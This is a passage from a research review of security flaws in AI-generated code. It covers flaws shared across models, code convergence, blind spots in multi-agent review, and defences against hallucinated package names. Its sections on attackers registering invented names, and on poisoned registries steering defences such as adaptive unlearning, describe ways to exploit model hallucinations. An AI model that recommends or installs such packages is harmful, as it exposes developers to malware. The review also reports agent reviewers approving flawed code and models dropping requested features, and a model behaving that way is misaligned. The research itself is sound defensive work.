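Kordonsky and colleagues instead emphasise the loss in hit rate when the profile comes from another model, and conclude that each model has a distinct profile. The hit rate fell by 25.7 percentage points for Grok and by about 14 for Composer and Claude 4.5 Opus. The loss was several times larger than the variation between repeated runs, which is good evidence that the profiles are somewhat distinct. But another model's profile may also miss flaws simply because it is shorter. The published CodeQL profiles cover 7 features for Gemini 3 Flash and 28 for Composer.

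The study included no human-written applications. People who build a login page with the same framework may leave out the same protections, so a profile of that framework might predict flaws as well as a profile of the model does. The results show that flaws in generated applications are partly predictable, but not that they are more predictable than flaws in human work. The test applications were also unedited, whereas the owners of live applications can change the code.

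### Three models with identical prompts

*Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (Kahn and Hastings, July 2026), a much smaller study, found that three models produced many of the same flaws. Kahn and Hastings gave ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini identical prompts for three office tasks: collecting product prices from a website, emailing a list of recipients, and sorting new files into folders. Each model wrote one Python script per task. Claude Code then listed up to five security problems in each of the nine scripts and merged the duplicates, which left 17 classes of flaw. Nine classes appeared in code from all three models, five in code from two, and three in code from one.

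Nine scripts are too few to establish how often models share flaws, and with only one attempt at each task, a model's habits can't be distinguished from chance. In its review, Claude Code reported 45 problems, the maximum for nine scripts, so it may have left out others that would have changed the overlap. A single reviewer may also look for the same problems in every script, or group different problems under one name, and either would exaggerate the similarity between models. Nobody confirmed the findings by hand, and some, such as unused code, are hardly vulnerabilities. The overlap figures also imply 40 appearances of a flaw class, but the totals for the three models (13, 14 and 12) add up to 39.

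Some of the shared flaws came from the instructions. One prompt asked for a script that accepts any web address from the user, and Claude Code criticised all three price-collecting scripts for trusting the address. Another asked for a script that reads folder names from a settings file, and Claude Code criticised all three file-sorting scripts for trusting the folder names. A human programmer following these instructions could easily have made the same mistakes, but Kahn and Hastings had no human scripts for comparison.

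### What switching models changes

The two studies suggest that a team that switches from one popular model to another will keep many of the same flaws and replace some of the others with new ones. Suppose many applications were written with the same model, and the developers of half of them switch to another model and rebuild. An exploit for a flaw specific to the old model loses half its targets, but an exploit for a flaw that both models produce loses none.

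*Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) provides larger and more direct evidence from running the code and attacking it instead of relying on warnings. The study gave 32 models from seven companies 119 short programming tasks in five languages, and each model attempted every task 100 times. Of the 31 weakness classes tested, log injection and HTTP response splitting stayed near the maximum failure rate in almost every model. In HTTP response splitting, a visitor's text adds lines to the header of a web server's reply. Only OpenAI's models made progress on this weakness. GPT-5 avoided it in more than half of its working programs, but the company's newest models in the test lost part of this gain. The study left out Claude because an earlier study had run the same tasks on it. The earlier study found the same two persistent weaknesses.

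For other flaws, the choice of model made a large difference. GPT-5.6 Sol avoided cross-site scripting in all of its working programs, while Qwen's models had the maximum failure rate. Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek's models usually introduced a flaw in database-like searches of XML files, which OpenAI's models avoided. Several weakness classes had only one or two tasks, so these results are better evidence that models differ than that any particular model is best.

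Upgrading to a newer model can also bring back old flaws or introduce new ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro often wrote programs that ran a visitor's text as code, a mistake that Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost eliminated. In another task, the newest flagship models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek all replaced their predecessors' plain text search with a more flexible one that an attacker could exploit to exhaust the server's resources. A team that switched from one of these new models to another would still have had the flaw.

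The programming language sometimes mattered more than the model. Across all 32 models, 73% of working Go programs and 4% of working Python programs checked signed tokens insecurely. The Python library requires the programmer to name the permitted signature method, so almost every Python program did.

The tool that runs the model may matter too. In Flood's main test, the 23 models without a coding tool had security scores between 54% and 63%. GPT-5.4 scored 59.5% on its own but 78.7% in OpenAI's Codex. Claude Opus 4.6 gained less from Claude Code, rising from 55.9% to 63.4%. Flood's automatic checks covered security patterns but not whether the code worked, which may explain why the older StarCoder2 scored higher than GPT-5.4 did without Codex.

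Switching models most clearly affects values that a model makes up, such as the repeated secret keys Invicti found, although the new model's keys may be just as easy to guess.

Experiments on ordinary programming errors suggest how much independence a mixture of models provides. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 models' solutions to 224 problems. It combined three solutions by majority vote, which corrects an error only if most of the solutions avoid it. The vote achieved 43% of the improvement that independent errors would have allowed, and less than 30% when all the solutions came from one model. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) found a similar lack of independence among 48 programs that agents from several companies wrote to the same specification.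 Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million test inputs, when chance would predict about 115. Security flaws may overlap more or less than these errors do, but using several models will probably reduce the correlation between projects without bringing it close to zero.

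## Whether AI tools make code more alike

A model may repeat a flaw in every test, but separate projects will share it only if developers keep the code the model wrote. The largest study of finished work, which used programming contest entries, found that people's code has become more similar in wording since ChatGPT appeared, but found little sign that people solve problems in more similar ways.

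### A narrower range of solutions

Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2024), in *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, introduced the term generative monoculture for a model's tendency to produce less varied output than the human work it probably learned from. To test for it, one chooses an attribute h, such as the algorithms a program uses, and a measure of spread. Generative monoculture is present if:

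spread of h in the model's output < spread of h in the human sources

For code, the researchers took 100 easy problems from the competition site Codeforces, with 20 correct human solutions in Python for each. GPT-4 made 100 attempts at every problem and Claude 3 Sonnet made 200, so that each model had at least 20 correct solutions to compare. GPT-3.5 then labelled the algorithms in each solution by broad type, such as sorting or dynamic programming. The researchers compared the solutions to each problem in pairs using Jaccard similarity, the measure of overlap that Churilov used for invented package names. By this measure, the models' solutions covered a narrower range of algorithms than people's did. The difference was even larger with a plagiarism detector, which scored the human solutions zero on every problem and gave GPT-4's solutions very high scores.

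GPT-4's solutions were less varied but better in quality. Its attempts were correct more than twice as often as human submissions, and its correct solutions ran faster and used less memory. Claude 3 Sonnet's solutions also lacked variety, but were less efficient than people's. Uniform code can therefore be good or mediocre, and the same applies to security. For example, a model that always wrote parameterised queries would make code both more alike and safer.

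This comparison shows what would happen if 20 people sent a model the same request and accepted its answers unchanged. Real developers word their requests differently, work in different projects and edit the results. Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran warned that similar code could lead to similar vulnerabilities at several large companies, but did not test the code for vulnerabilities.

### The spread of seed 42

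Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, studied 61,565 finished, public Python submissions to 285 contests on Kaggle, from 2019 to mid-2026. Kaggle is a website that runs machine-learning contests, and everyone in a contest works on the same problem with the same data.

A random seed is a number that sets the starting point for a program's random choices. Running the program again with the same seed gives the same results. Programmers generally treat the value as arbitrary, and many choose 42, the answer to the ultimate question in Douglas Adams's comic novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*.

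When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, about 42% of the submissions that set a seed used 42, and the share was rising by 0.3 percentage points a month. It then rose by about 1.2 points a month, reaching 91.9% in May 2026. Burtch's text gives the later rise as 0.92 points a month, but in the regression that figure is how much the monthly rate increased. The chance that two randomly picked seeded submissions both used 42 rose from 18% when ChatGPT came out to 84% in May 2026. In a separate sample of machine-learning code on GitHub, the share using 42 passed 70% in early 2026.

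A predictable seed is harmless in an experiment that is meant to be repeatable, but it would be a serious flaw in a program that generates passwords. An attacker could guess the passwords, just as they could guess the repeated secret keys that Invicti found.

### Wording and approach

To see whether the rest of the code had also become more alike, Burtch removed comments, hid the seed values, and compared submissions to the same contest in two ways.

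The first measure, TF-IDF, compares programs by their wording. It counts the words and symbols in each program, singly and in adjacent pairs, and gives more weight to those that few other programs contain. Two programs are close if they share unusual terms, such as variable names. The second measure uses Voyage code-3, a code-search model, to turn each program into a list of 1,024 numbers. Programs that do similar things get similar lists, even if their wording differs.

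Burtch checked the measures on 25 artificial programs that combined five machine-learning methods with five styles of naming variables. These are the average distances between pairs, where 0 means identical:

| Pair of programs | Distance in wording (TF-IDF) | Distance in approach (Voyage) |
|---|---|---|
| Same method, different names | 0.75 | 0.03 |
| Different method, same names | 0.10 | 0.27 |

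Each measure responded mainly to the difference it was supposed to detect. But the test varied only the method and the names, so it does not show that Voyage would detect a small difference inside a method, such as a missing security check.

The study also calculated an effective rank for each contest, which is roughly the number of independent ways in which its submissions differ. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of the total variation that lie along each direction, then:

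Effective rank = exp(−Σ pₖ log pₖ)

The rank is 1 when submissions vary along a single direction and 30 when they vary evenly over 30 directions. A contest's submissions can be close together on average and still differ in many ways, so the rank provides information that the average distance does not.

Burtch then fitted a trend before and after ChatGPT's release:

y = β₀ + β₁t + β₂P + β₃tP + error

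Here y is the measure of similarity, t is the number of months since the release, and P is 1 after the release and 0 before it. The important term is β₃, the change in the monthly trend.

| Measure | Level at ChatGPT's release | Change in monthly trend (β₃) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance in wording | 0.78 | −0.0017 | −0.0029 to −0.0005 |
| Distance in approach | 0.56 | −0.0007 | −0.0021 to +0.0006 |
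| Effective rank, wording | 33.5 | −0.160 | −0.239 to −0.081 |
| Effective rank, approach | 25.2 | +0.044 | −0.019 to +0.106 |

The distance in wording was flat before the release, then fell by 0.0017 a month, which adds up to about 0.07 by May 2026, or 9% of the starting level. Neither measure of approach changed significantly. Average distance is weak evidence that approaches stayed diverse, because its confidence interval for approach includes a fall as large as the one in wording. Effective rank is stronger evidence, because its intervals for wording and approach do not overlap.

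### Limits of the before-and-after design

ChatGPT was available during every contest after November 2022, so there is no comparison group without it. New libraries, new tutorials or different kinds of contest could also have changed the code. Burtch's wording result held after adjusting for each contest's subject and after excluding copied submissions. It also held among contestants who had taken part before ChatGPT, so an influx of beginners does not explain it.

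A more direct test used a classifier that recognises comments typical of language models. Submissions had more similar wording in contests with more of these comments. Their approaches were also somewhat more similar, which is some evidence that approaches converged, though the effect was about half as large. Controlling for contestant and contest, a submission with the highest possible AI score was 12.5 percentage points more likely to use 42 as its seed than one with the lowest. The overall rise in the use of 42 was much larger, at about 50 points. Some of the difference may come from AI-assisted code without typical comments, and some from people copying 42 from one another.

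Kaggle is also an unusual setting. Contestants choose which submissions to publish, and competition gives them a reason to try something different. A team building a routine invoice page has no such incentive, and Burtch suggests that approaches may converge more in routine work.

Similar code may have had a downside even on Kaggle. During a contest, the site ranks entries on one part of the hidden test data, then uses another part for the final result. Severe drops in score from the first ranking to the final one were about twice as common in the contests with the most similar submissions, but a typical contest in that group did no worse than a diverse one. This resembles the variance formula, where correlation makes bad outcomes more common without much change in the ordinary case. However, most of the differences in similarity came from the contests' tasks, so this result does not show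 that AI caused the drops.

### Established projects

Marchezan, Lefeuvre and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI-Assisted Development Homogenize Software?*, found no general increase in similarity in 50 long-lived open-source projects, half in Java and half in Python. They compared versions from 2021, 2024 and 2026. All the 2026 versions showed signs of coding agents. Similarity between functions fell in Java after 2021 and did not change significantly in Python.

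The fall in similarity among Java functions may come from the method. The researchers matched each function with its 20 nearest neighbours. For 2021 they searched about a million functions that had accumulated over the projects' lifetimes, but for the later versions they searched only the 90,000 to 100,000 new ones. A larger pool is more likely to contain a close match, which would make the older code look more repetitive. The pools for 2024 and 2026 were about the same size, and similarity did not differ significantly between those years.

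Marchezan and colleagues also studied a different question from Burtch's. They compared functions within each project, whereas correlated insecurity depends on similarity between projects. A project could become more varied internally while becoming more like other projects.

### Choices left to the model

Burtch's explanation for the Kaggle results is that people's code converges where they leave choices to the model. A contestant may ask for a particular machine-learning method without specifying the seed, the variable names or how to load the data. The model fills in those details in its usual way, while the methods contestants choose stay as varied as before.

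The parts of the code that converged fit this account. Variable names, library names and the functions for loading, handling and plotting data became more alike, but calls to machine-learning algorithms did not. The convergence in libraries matters for the supply chain because a compromised package reaches more projects if more of them depend on it.

Security settings are probably choices of this kind, although Burtch did not measure them. In *From Preventive to Reactive* (Bappy, Hossain and colleagues, 2026), 15 professional software engineers took part in interviews and in observed coding sessions with Google's Gemini CLI. Nobody in the coding sessions included security requirements in the first prompt, not even those who had just described the relevant vulnerability in the interview. The sample is small, but written instructions for coding agents often omit security too. *When "Do Not"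 Is Not Deny* (2026) cites a study of 2,303 instruction files, only 14.8% of which had any content about security.

*Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) points out that a model given no security requirements has to guess which ones apply. Asking for security can also leave more package choices to the tool. In *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026), a fixed paragraph of security requirements reduced scanner findings in generated web applications but roughly doubled the number of packages they declared, and the tool chose those packages.

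When programmers leave a choice to a model, their projects end up with similar code only if models tend to choose the same thing. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Precedent or Intent?* with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol. They gave the agents six choices in which either option worked, such as whether to return an identifier as a number or as text. With no existing examples to follow, all four agents preferred the same option in all six cases. None of the choices concerned security, and the study did not compare the agents with human programmers, who might well have had the same preferences.

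When a project's existing code went against these shared preferences, the agents followed the existing code in 359 of 360 trials. The prompt told them to follow the project's conventions, so the result is weak evidence of what they would do without that instruction. Still, it is consistent with the finding by Pearce and colleagues that Copilot copied secure or insecure queries from the same file. Shared defaults should therefore matter most in new applications, which have no conventions yet.

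A shared default can also be safer than what people choose. For example, cross-origin resource sharing (CORS) settings on a server control which other websites can read its responses through a browser. *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance* (2026) found that common human answers allow any website, which is the quickest way to make a blocked request work, while models' answers more often list the permitted sites. If developers left this choice to a model, their code might become both more alike and more secure.

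In *The Illusion of Secure LLM Code*, Singh et al. (2026) checked login code from Google Antigravity, Cursor, GitHub Copilot and OpenAI's Codex. Every tool's code failed the check for a configured CORS policy under all four prompts, including one that asked for secure code. The tools all left out the same thing, but the omission may not be a vulnerability, because browsers normally stop other websites from reading a server's responses when the server has no CORS policy.

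### Teams of reviewing agents

Developers can also leave the security review to models, which may then overlook the same flaws. *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at Apple and the Mila institute, tested teams in which one agent wrote code and four others reviewed it, one each for security, correctness, efficiency and readability. In each of five rounds, the reviewers commented on the code and scored it from 1 (not ready to deploy) to 5 (ready), and the first agent revised it in response to their comments.

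The teams worked on 280 unfinished Python and C++ programs designed to lead a model into writing a vulnerability. In the main tests, all five agents in a team used the same model. The researchers tried nine open models: three versions of Qwen and two each of DeepSeek V4, Nemotron 3 and Kimi K2. They ran every team ten times and scanned the code with CodeQL.

The reviews reduced the overall rate of vulnerabilities by up to 50%. But in code that the reviewers gave an average score of 3 or higher, some types of flaw became more common over the rounds. One was log injection, which models also handled badly in the tests by Veracode and by Santos de Moura and colleagues. Another was open redirection, which lets an attacker use a link to a trusted site to send visitors to a fraudulent one. Several of these flaws became more common with more than one model.

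Part of this increase comes from the reviewers approving more programs in later rounds. Suppose they approve 100 programs in the first round, 10% of which have a certain flaw, and 200 in the last round, 7% of which have it. The number of approved programs with the flaw rises from 10 to 14, even though the flaw has become less common. Ganesh and colleagues attribute the increase both to the reviewers' overconfidence and to new flaws that the writing agent introduced. Either way, a developer who relied on the reviewers' approval would deploy more programs with that flaw.

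The reviewers' scores also moved closer together and changed less with each round. Once the reviewers had agreed that a program was ready, they were unlikely to notice a flaw that a later revision introduced. Four favourable scores are therefore much weaker evidence than four independent opinions.

Running the teams again with different random seeds varied the code but did not remove the shared blind spots. Using one model to write the code and another to review it did not remove them either. The researchers tried all six pairings of Qwen3-Coder-Next, Nemotron 3 Super and Kimi K2.7 Code, and certain flaws still increased over the rounds. These results are evidence against relying on a second model to catch the first one's mistakes, at least among these three models. They are weaker evidence against a mixed panel, because all four code reviewers in each pairing used the same model. The code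 tests included no models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

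## Defences against invented packages

Invented packages are easier to prevent than most mistakes in generated code because anyone can look up a package name in a registry, while no such list exists for the flaws that reviewing models overlook. One method removed invented packages entirely from install commands in its tests. But most of these defences accept any registered name, even one registered by an attacker. Stopping an attack depends mainly on rules about which registered packages a developer or agent may install.

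### Changing the model

In their baseline study, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues tried fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on selected examples, in this case ones free of invented packages. *PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuning cut the invented share of packages from 16.1% to 2.7% for DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B and from 26.3% to 10.3% for CodeLlama 7B. However, DeepSeek-Coder's score on HumanEval, a standard test of short programming tasks, fell from 72.6% to 45.7%, and CodeLlama's fell from 18.3% to 4.3%. Few developers would accept that loss to avoid invented packages, because most commands to install them fail anyway.

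Two newer methods target package names more narrowly. Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Ghostbusters*, call theirs adaptive unlearning. The model answers programming prompts, and software looks up every package it names on PyPI. The software then sorts the text of the answers into real package names, invented names and everything else, and training minimises a weighted sum:

L = 1.00 × L(real names) + 1.25 × L(invented names) + 1.00 × L(everything else)

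The first term falls as the model makes real names more likely, and the second falls as it makes invented names less likely. The third keeps the rest of the model's writing stable. An early version of the method lacked this term and badly damaged the model's coding. Once a prompt stops producing invented packages, or after five rounds, the model rewords it and training continues on the new version. Without rewording, the smaller model's rate of invented packages stayed at 11% to 13%, compared with 3.9% after six rewordings.

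*Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the other method, BOUND. BOUND finds the five blocks of a model's weights that most affect its preference for invented package names over real ones, and trains corrections to those blocks on 50 prompts. The corrections take up less than a megabyte.

| Method | Model | Invented before, % | Invented after, % | Change in HumanEval score, points |
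|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 16.1 | 2.7 | −26.9 |
| Fine-tuning | CodeLlama 7B | 26.3 | 10.3 | −14.0 |
| Adaptive unlearning | DeepSeek-Coder 7B | 21.2 | 2.6 | +6.7 |
| Adaptive unlearning | DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite 16B | 27.8 | 6.1 | −7.9 |
| BOUND | DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 44.1 | 17.1 | −1.4 |
| BOUND | Qwen3 8B | 45.6 | 9.3 | −1.4 |
| BOUND | Llama 3.1 8B | 43.0 | 19.6 | +0.6 |

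The starting rates differ because both newer studies chose prompts that often lead to invented packages. The 40 prompts used to test adaptive unlearning were rewordings of its 20 training prompts, so the results are weak evidence of how well it works on unfamiliar tasks.

BOUND's results come from hundreds of prompts outside its training data, but those prompts asked for lists of useful packages. When the edited models wrote install commands, the average rate of invented packages fell only from 33.4% to 22.0%. When they wrote code, it fell from 26.2% to 22.8%. These smaller reductions are more relevant to coding agents, which mostly write code and install commands.

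A low rate of invented packages can also mean that a model has stopped naming packages. In the same tests, Llama 3.1 wrote install commands that contained no packages, real or invented, after ordinary fine-tuning.

### Restricting names as the model writes them

PackMonitor leaves the model unchanged and controls which package names it can write. It works in four steps:

1. Before anyone uses the model, software turns a list of valid names into a map of every sequence of characters that leads to one of them. Liu, Liu and colleagues used all 706,618 names then on PyPI.
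2. As the model writes, a parser follows the text and does nothing until it finds `pip install` in a block of code.
3. For each piece of the package name, the software works out which pieces could still lead to a name on the list, and gives all the others a probability of zero.
4. The model can end the name only when it has written a complete entry from the list. The process then repeats for any further names in the command.

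Suppose the list contains only `pandas`, `pandera` and `pillow`, and the model has written "pan". It gives the next piece a 60% chance of being "el", a 30% chance of "das" and a 10% chance of "dera". No name on the list begins with "panel", so PackMonitor rules out "el" and rescales the rest:

P(das) = 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.10) = 0.75

P(dera) = 0.10 / (0.30 + 0.10) = 0.25

The model can no longer recommend `panel`, a real package, so the list has to be complete and up to date.

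In tests on five open models with 6.7 to 8 billion parameters, PackMonitor reduced the share of invented packages in install commands from between 3.3% and 8.4% to zero. Answers took 0.06 to 0.58 seconds (7% to 28%) longer. HumanEval scores did not change, but this was almost guaranteed because HumanEval tasks involve writing functions, not install commands.

A rate of zero means only that every name was on the list. If a model starts to write an invented name, PackMonitor steers it to a registered name with the same beginning. The command would usually have failed harmlessly with the invented name, but with the substitute the developer may install a package that is unrelated to the task or even malicious. Liu, Liu and colleagues did not measure how often the substitute suited the task.

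The tests also covered only `pip install` commands in chat answers. PackMonitor does not yet cover coding agents or files that list a project's dependencies. It also needs control over how the model chooses each token. A company that runs the model has that control, but a customer who uses it over the internet usually doesn't.

### Seven defences compared

An August 2026 study, *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, compared seven ways to reduce invented packages without retraining. It used eight open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, each prompted to recommend packages for 1,000 tasks per language.

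Retrieval searches the registry for five relevant packages and adds them to the prompt. Self-refinement has the model criticise and revise its own answer up to five times. The other five methods change how the model picks each piece of text. Greedy decoding, for example, always takes the most likely piece, and nudging lets a second model step in when the first is unsure. These are the average percentages of invented packages across the eight models:

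| Language | No defence | Retrieval | Self-refinement | Greedy decoding | Nudging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 22.2 | 11.5 | 19.0 | 19.4 | 18.9 |
| JavaScript | 23.4 | 36.1 | 18.1 | 18.2 | 18.5 |
| Ruby | 35.1 | 11.7 | 31.9 | 30.3 | 33.0 |
| Rust | 38.2 | 13.3 | 33.4 | 34.7 | 35.7 |
| All four | 29.7 | 18.1 | 25.6 | 25.6 | 26.5 |

The other three methods compare the model's predictions with those of a weaker model or of its own earlier layers. They averaged between 29.8% and 38.0%, no better than using no defence.

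Retrieval had the lowest rate of invented packages in 19 of the 32 combinations of model and language, but in JavaScript it raised the rate for seven of the eight models. The researchers suspect that the npm search index or its settings caused the increase, so a team that adds retrieval should test it in each language it uses. Greedy decoding adds no overhead and kept the recommendations most useful, measured by comparing them with packages suited to the task.

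The researchers also told the models to install packages that do not exist, as a misleading tutorial might. Without a defence, an average of 73% of the packages named in the answers were invented. Retrieval and self-refinement each lowered this to about 60%, which is not enough to protect a developer who starts with a wrong package name.

### Why checking that a name exists is not enough

The usual advice, to confirm that a package exists before installing it, does not protect against an attacker who has already registered the invented name. If nobody has registered it, the installation fails anyway. An earlier check can still keep an invented name out of code and documentation, where it might stay until someone registers it, as happened with `react-codeshift`.

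A suggested name may also belong to a real but unrelated package. *Slopsquatting: checking that the package exists is not a defence* (Schipper, 2026) gives the example of `tabula`. A model asked to extract tables from PDF files may suggest `pip install tabula`, but that package formats text tables and had its last release in 2012. The right package is `tabula-py`. The two are easy to confuse because code that uses `tabula-py` imports it with `import tabula`.

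An existence check can also raise false alarms. Schipper looked up the 34 different packages that coding agents had tried to install on one computer in August 2026. Only one was missing from the registries, and it was a program that Schipper had written but never published.

*Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) describes a detector that checks whether a package exists and, if it does, judges it by its name and registry records. Raj and Sahu tested the detector mainly on Llama 3.1 8B, with 300 prompts that included many deliberate traps. Of the detector's 179 warnings, 90 concerned names already on PyPI, and they conclude that half of the invented packages were existing squats or poor imitations.

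That conclusion is probably too strong. Six names, including `tabula`, account for 54 of the 90 warnings, and all six are the correct import names of well-known packages. The detector reads import statements as well as install commands, so many of these warnings may concern correct code. Raj and Sahu also say they did not check every flagged package. Still, a developer or agent who sees `import tabula` fail and runs `pip install tabula` will get the wrong package.

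### When the registry misleads the defence

Most of the methods above use the registry to decide which names are valid, so an attacker can make an invented name valid by registering it. Adaptive unlearning then reinforces the name instead of suppressing it, and the model learns to recommend the attacker's package without anything in the process raising an alarm. *LLM Ghostbusters* recommends training with a copy of the registry audited for such names. PackMonitor would also allow the name after its next list update, and retrieval could put the attacker's description of the package into the prompt.

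BOUND's training data used a stricter rule, which counts a package as valid only if it had a release before the model's knowledge cutoff, the date when the model's own training data ends. If an attacker registers a name after seeing the finished model invent it, the rule still treats the name as invented. PackMonitor could get similar protection from an older list. However, this approach also treats genuine new packages as invented.

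Another approach is to look for signs that a registered package is suspicious. Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui (2026), in *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code*, give each warning a probability instead of simply blocking the package. A package less than 180 days old with no named author starts at 30%, a figure based on the researchers' judgement. They then update it as people review such packages:

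Probability = (3 + s) / (10 + s + f)

Here s is the number of reviewed packages that proved bad, and f is the number that proved harmless. After 20 harmless packages and no bad ones, the probability falls to 3/30, or 10%. A company could send packages above 20% to a reviewer and block only those above 90%.

In 1,734 programs from six models, checks of registry records added ten warnings to those from a plain registry check. All ten concerned the same two packages, which the prompts had requested by name, and the researchers did not judge either to be malicious. The test therefore shows that registry records contain extra information, but not that they would expose an attack. An attacker can fill in an author's name, and an honest new project may look suspicious for months.

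### Rules at the registry

A registry can protect the users of every model at once by blocking registration of an invented name. PyPI's naming rules, which were not designed for this purpose, had already blocked 68 of the 109 Python names (62%) on Churilov's earlier list.

Blocking the remaining names would be easy, and it would also protect people who copy an old command from a web page. npm already uses placeholders to block the names of removed malware. But a registry cannot reserve every name a model might invent. In one test by Churilov, five models invented 2,282 names, and developers may want some of them for real projects.

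### Rules on the developer's machine

An approved list restricts installation to packages that someone has reviewed. Companies usually enforce it by pointing their installers at a private registry that holds only those packages. This is the strongest of the defences here because registering a package under an invented name does not make it installable. But someone has to review each new package and everything it depends on. A company that runs its own model could also give PackMonitor the approved list, so that nobody could steer the model to an unlisted package.

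A lockfile records the exact version of every package in a project, usually with a checksum that reveals any change to the files. The command `npm ci` installs only what the lockfile contains, and stops if the lockfile doesn't match the project's declared dependencies. This protects colleagues and build servers from unexpected changes. It doesn't protect the person who first adds a bad package, because the installer records that package in the lockfile like any other. A reviewer can still notice the new entry in the pull request.

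A waiting period makes the installer ignore any version less than, say, seven days old. pnpm, an alternative to npm's own installer, added such a setting in September 2025. A waiting period works best when attackers hijack a popular package, because its many users give researchers a good chance of finding the malware within days. It is less suited to slopsquatting, because the attacker can wait too. The first PhantomRaven packages went unreported from August to October 2025, so a seven-day wait would have expired long before they were reported. The two young packages that Hillah and colleagues flagged were already 65 and 156 days old. Waiting also delays urgent security fixes unless the developer makes an exception.

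pnpm has also blocked install scripts by default since version 10, released in January 2025, and lets developers approve the packages that need one. Python developers can get a similar effect by telling pip to accept only prebuilt packages, which have no build script to run. Neither setting stops malware that runs on import, as in the August 2026 npm flood.

### Checks before an agent installs something

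A separate program can inspect each of a coding agent's install commands before it runs. The program has to cover every way the agent can bring in a new package, including `npx` and edits to dependency files. It can apply the approved list and the waiting period automatically, and refer anything else to a person. That person needs to see the package's age, owner and purpose, since an invented name usually looks reasonable.

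An agent that tries again after a package is refused may invent another name. In the BOUND study's tests of self-refinement, software rejected each invented package, told the model to avoid it and asked for a new answer, for up to five rounds. The share of answers with at least one invented package fell from 85% to 60%. Raj and Sahu passed 85 failed requests from Llama 3.1 8B to the larger Llama 3.3 70B, and their detector flagged 71 of the new answers as well. They suggest using a model from another family but did not test one, and Churilov's universal names show that some errors would recur. It is safer for the agent to choose from approved packages or stop and ask.

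### One install request

Suppose a developer asks an agent to extract tables from PDF invoices. The right package is `tabula-py`, but the agent chooses another name. The table shows what each check would do in four cases.

| Check | Nobody has registered the name | An old, unrelated package has it | An attacker registered it yesterday | An attacker registered it three months ago |
|---|---|---|---|---|
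| Existence check | Stops it | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
| PackMonitor with today's list | Substitutes a registered name | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Approved list | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it |
| Lockfile, when adding a package | No effect, as the install fails | Records it | Records it | Records it |
| Seven-day waiting period | No effect, as the install fails | Misses it | Stops it for a week | Misses it |
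| Blocked install scripts | No effect, as the install fails | No protection | Delays the malware until import | Delays the malware until import |
| Warning for young packages with no named author | No effect, as the install fails | Misses it | May warn | May warn |

In the second case, someone will probably notice the mistake when the program fails to read a PDF. In the last case, the attacker may have copied the working code of `tabula-py` and added malware, so the program would pass its tests. If the company has no approved list, its best remaining protection is to run the agent and the new program in an isolated environment without passwords or customer data. The malware would still run there but could steal little.

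## Defences against repeated insecure patterns

Developers can't look up insecure code patterns in a registry as they can package names. The remedies are to make models write fewer flaws, to find flaws afterwards, or to change the tools so that the easiest choice is the safe one. The experiments below measure the average flaw rate, p, but not the correlation between projects, r, so the effect on r has to be inferred from the flaws that remain. If a remedy removes scattered mistakes but leaves the common ones, p falls while the remaining flaws become more alike.

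### Security instructions in prompts

The easiest defence is to ask for secure code. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* reports a test in which Claude Code with Opus 4.8 and Codex with GPT-5.5 each built 100 web applications twice, once from a plain description and once with a fixed paragraph of security requirements added. These requirements included parameterised queries, hashed passwords and no secrets in the source code. Adding them cut scanner findings per application by about a third with both tools, and nearly halved the high-severity findings in the code the tools wrote themselves.

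Three of the 200 applications built with the paragraph failed to start, compared with five of the 200 built without it, although the study did not check every feature. But Claude Code took almost twice as long with the paragraph, and the tools often added login systems to applications that had no users.

A one-sentence reminder can also help. The one that Wu and colleagues added made three of four models write much more secure code, and changed those models' share of working code by at most 2.5 percentage points. With the reminder, about half of their attempts were both working and secure on memory safety, file paths and deserialisation (rebuilding objects from stored data). They still did badly on flaws that depend on an unstated policy.

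Security instructions helped older models less. *Broken by Default* (2026) tested five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 50 prompts. The instructions lowered the average vulnerability rate only from 64.8% to 60.8%, and memory allocation flaws hardly changed in any model. *Prompt Structure Redistributes, Not Reduces* (Urmi, Pourleyli and colleagues, 2026) found that stronger security prompts lowered GPT-4o's high-severity findings from 20.8% to 13.6% but raised low-severity ones from 32% to 43.5%. The model also sometimes removed or rewrote unsafe features that the task explicitly requested.

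Other studies found the same conflict between security and function. *Rethinking Security in LLM Code Generation through Real-World Risk Scenarios* (2026) reports that security prompts cut vulnerability rates by 37% to 45%, but worked least reliably when the requested function conflicted with safe practice. In *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation*, software gave four open models relevant security guidance with each task. Their code became more secure but worked less often, which cancelled most of the benefit. In one task, four out of five answers rejected valid lists of preferred languages because their input checks were too strict.

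Security instructions lower p but probably reduce r less. They help prevent flaws that models can already avoid, and the remaining flaws fall into the same few classes for every model. A prompt can prevent some of these by including the project's policy, such as which customers may see an invoice.

### Training models to write secure code

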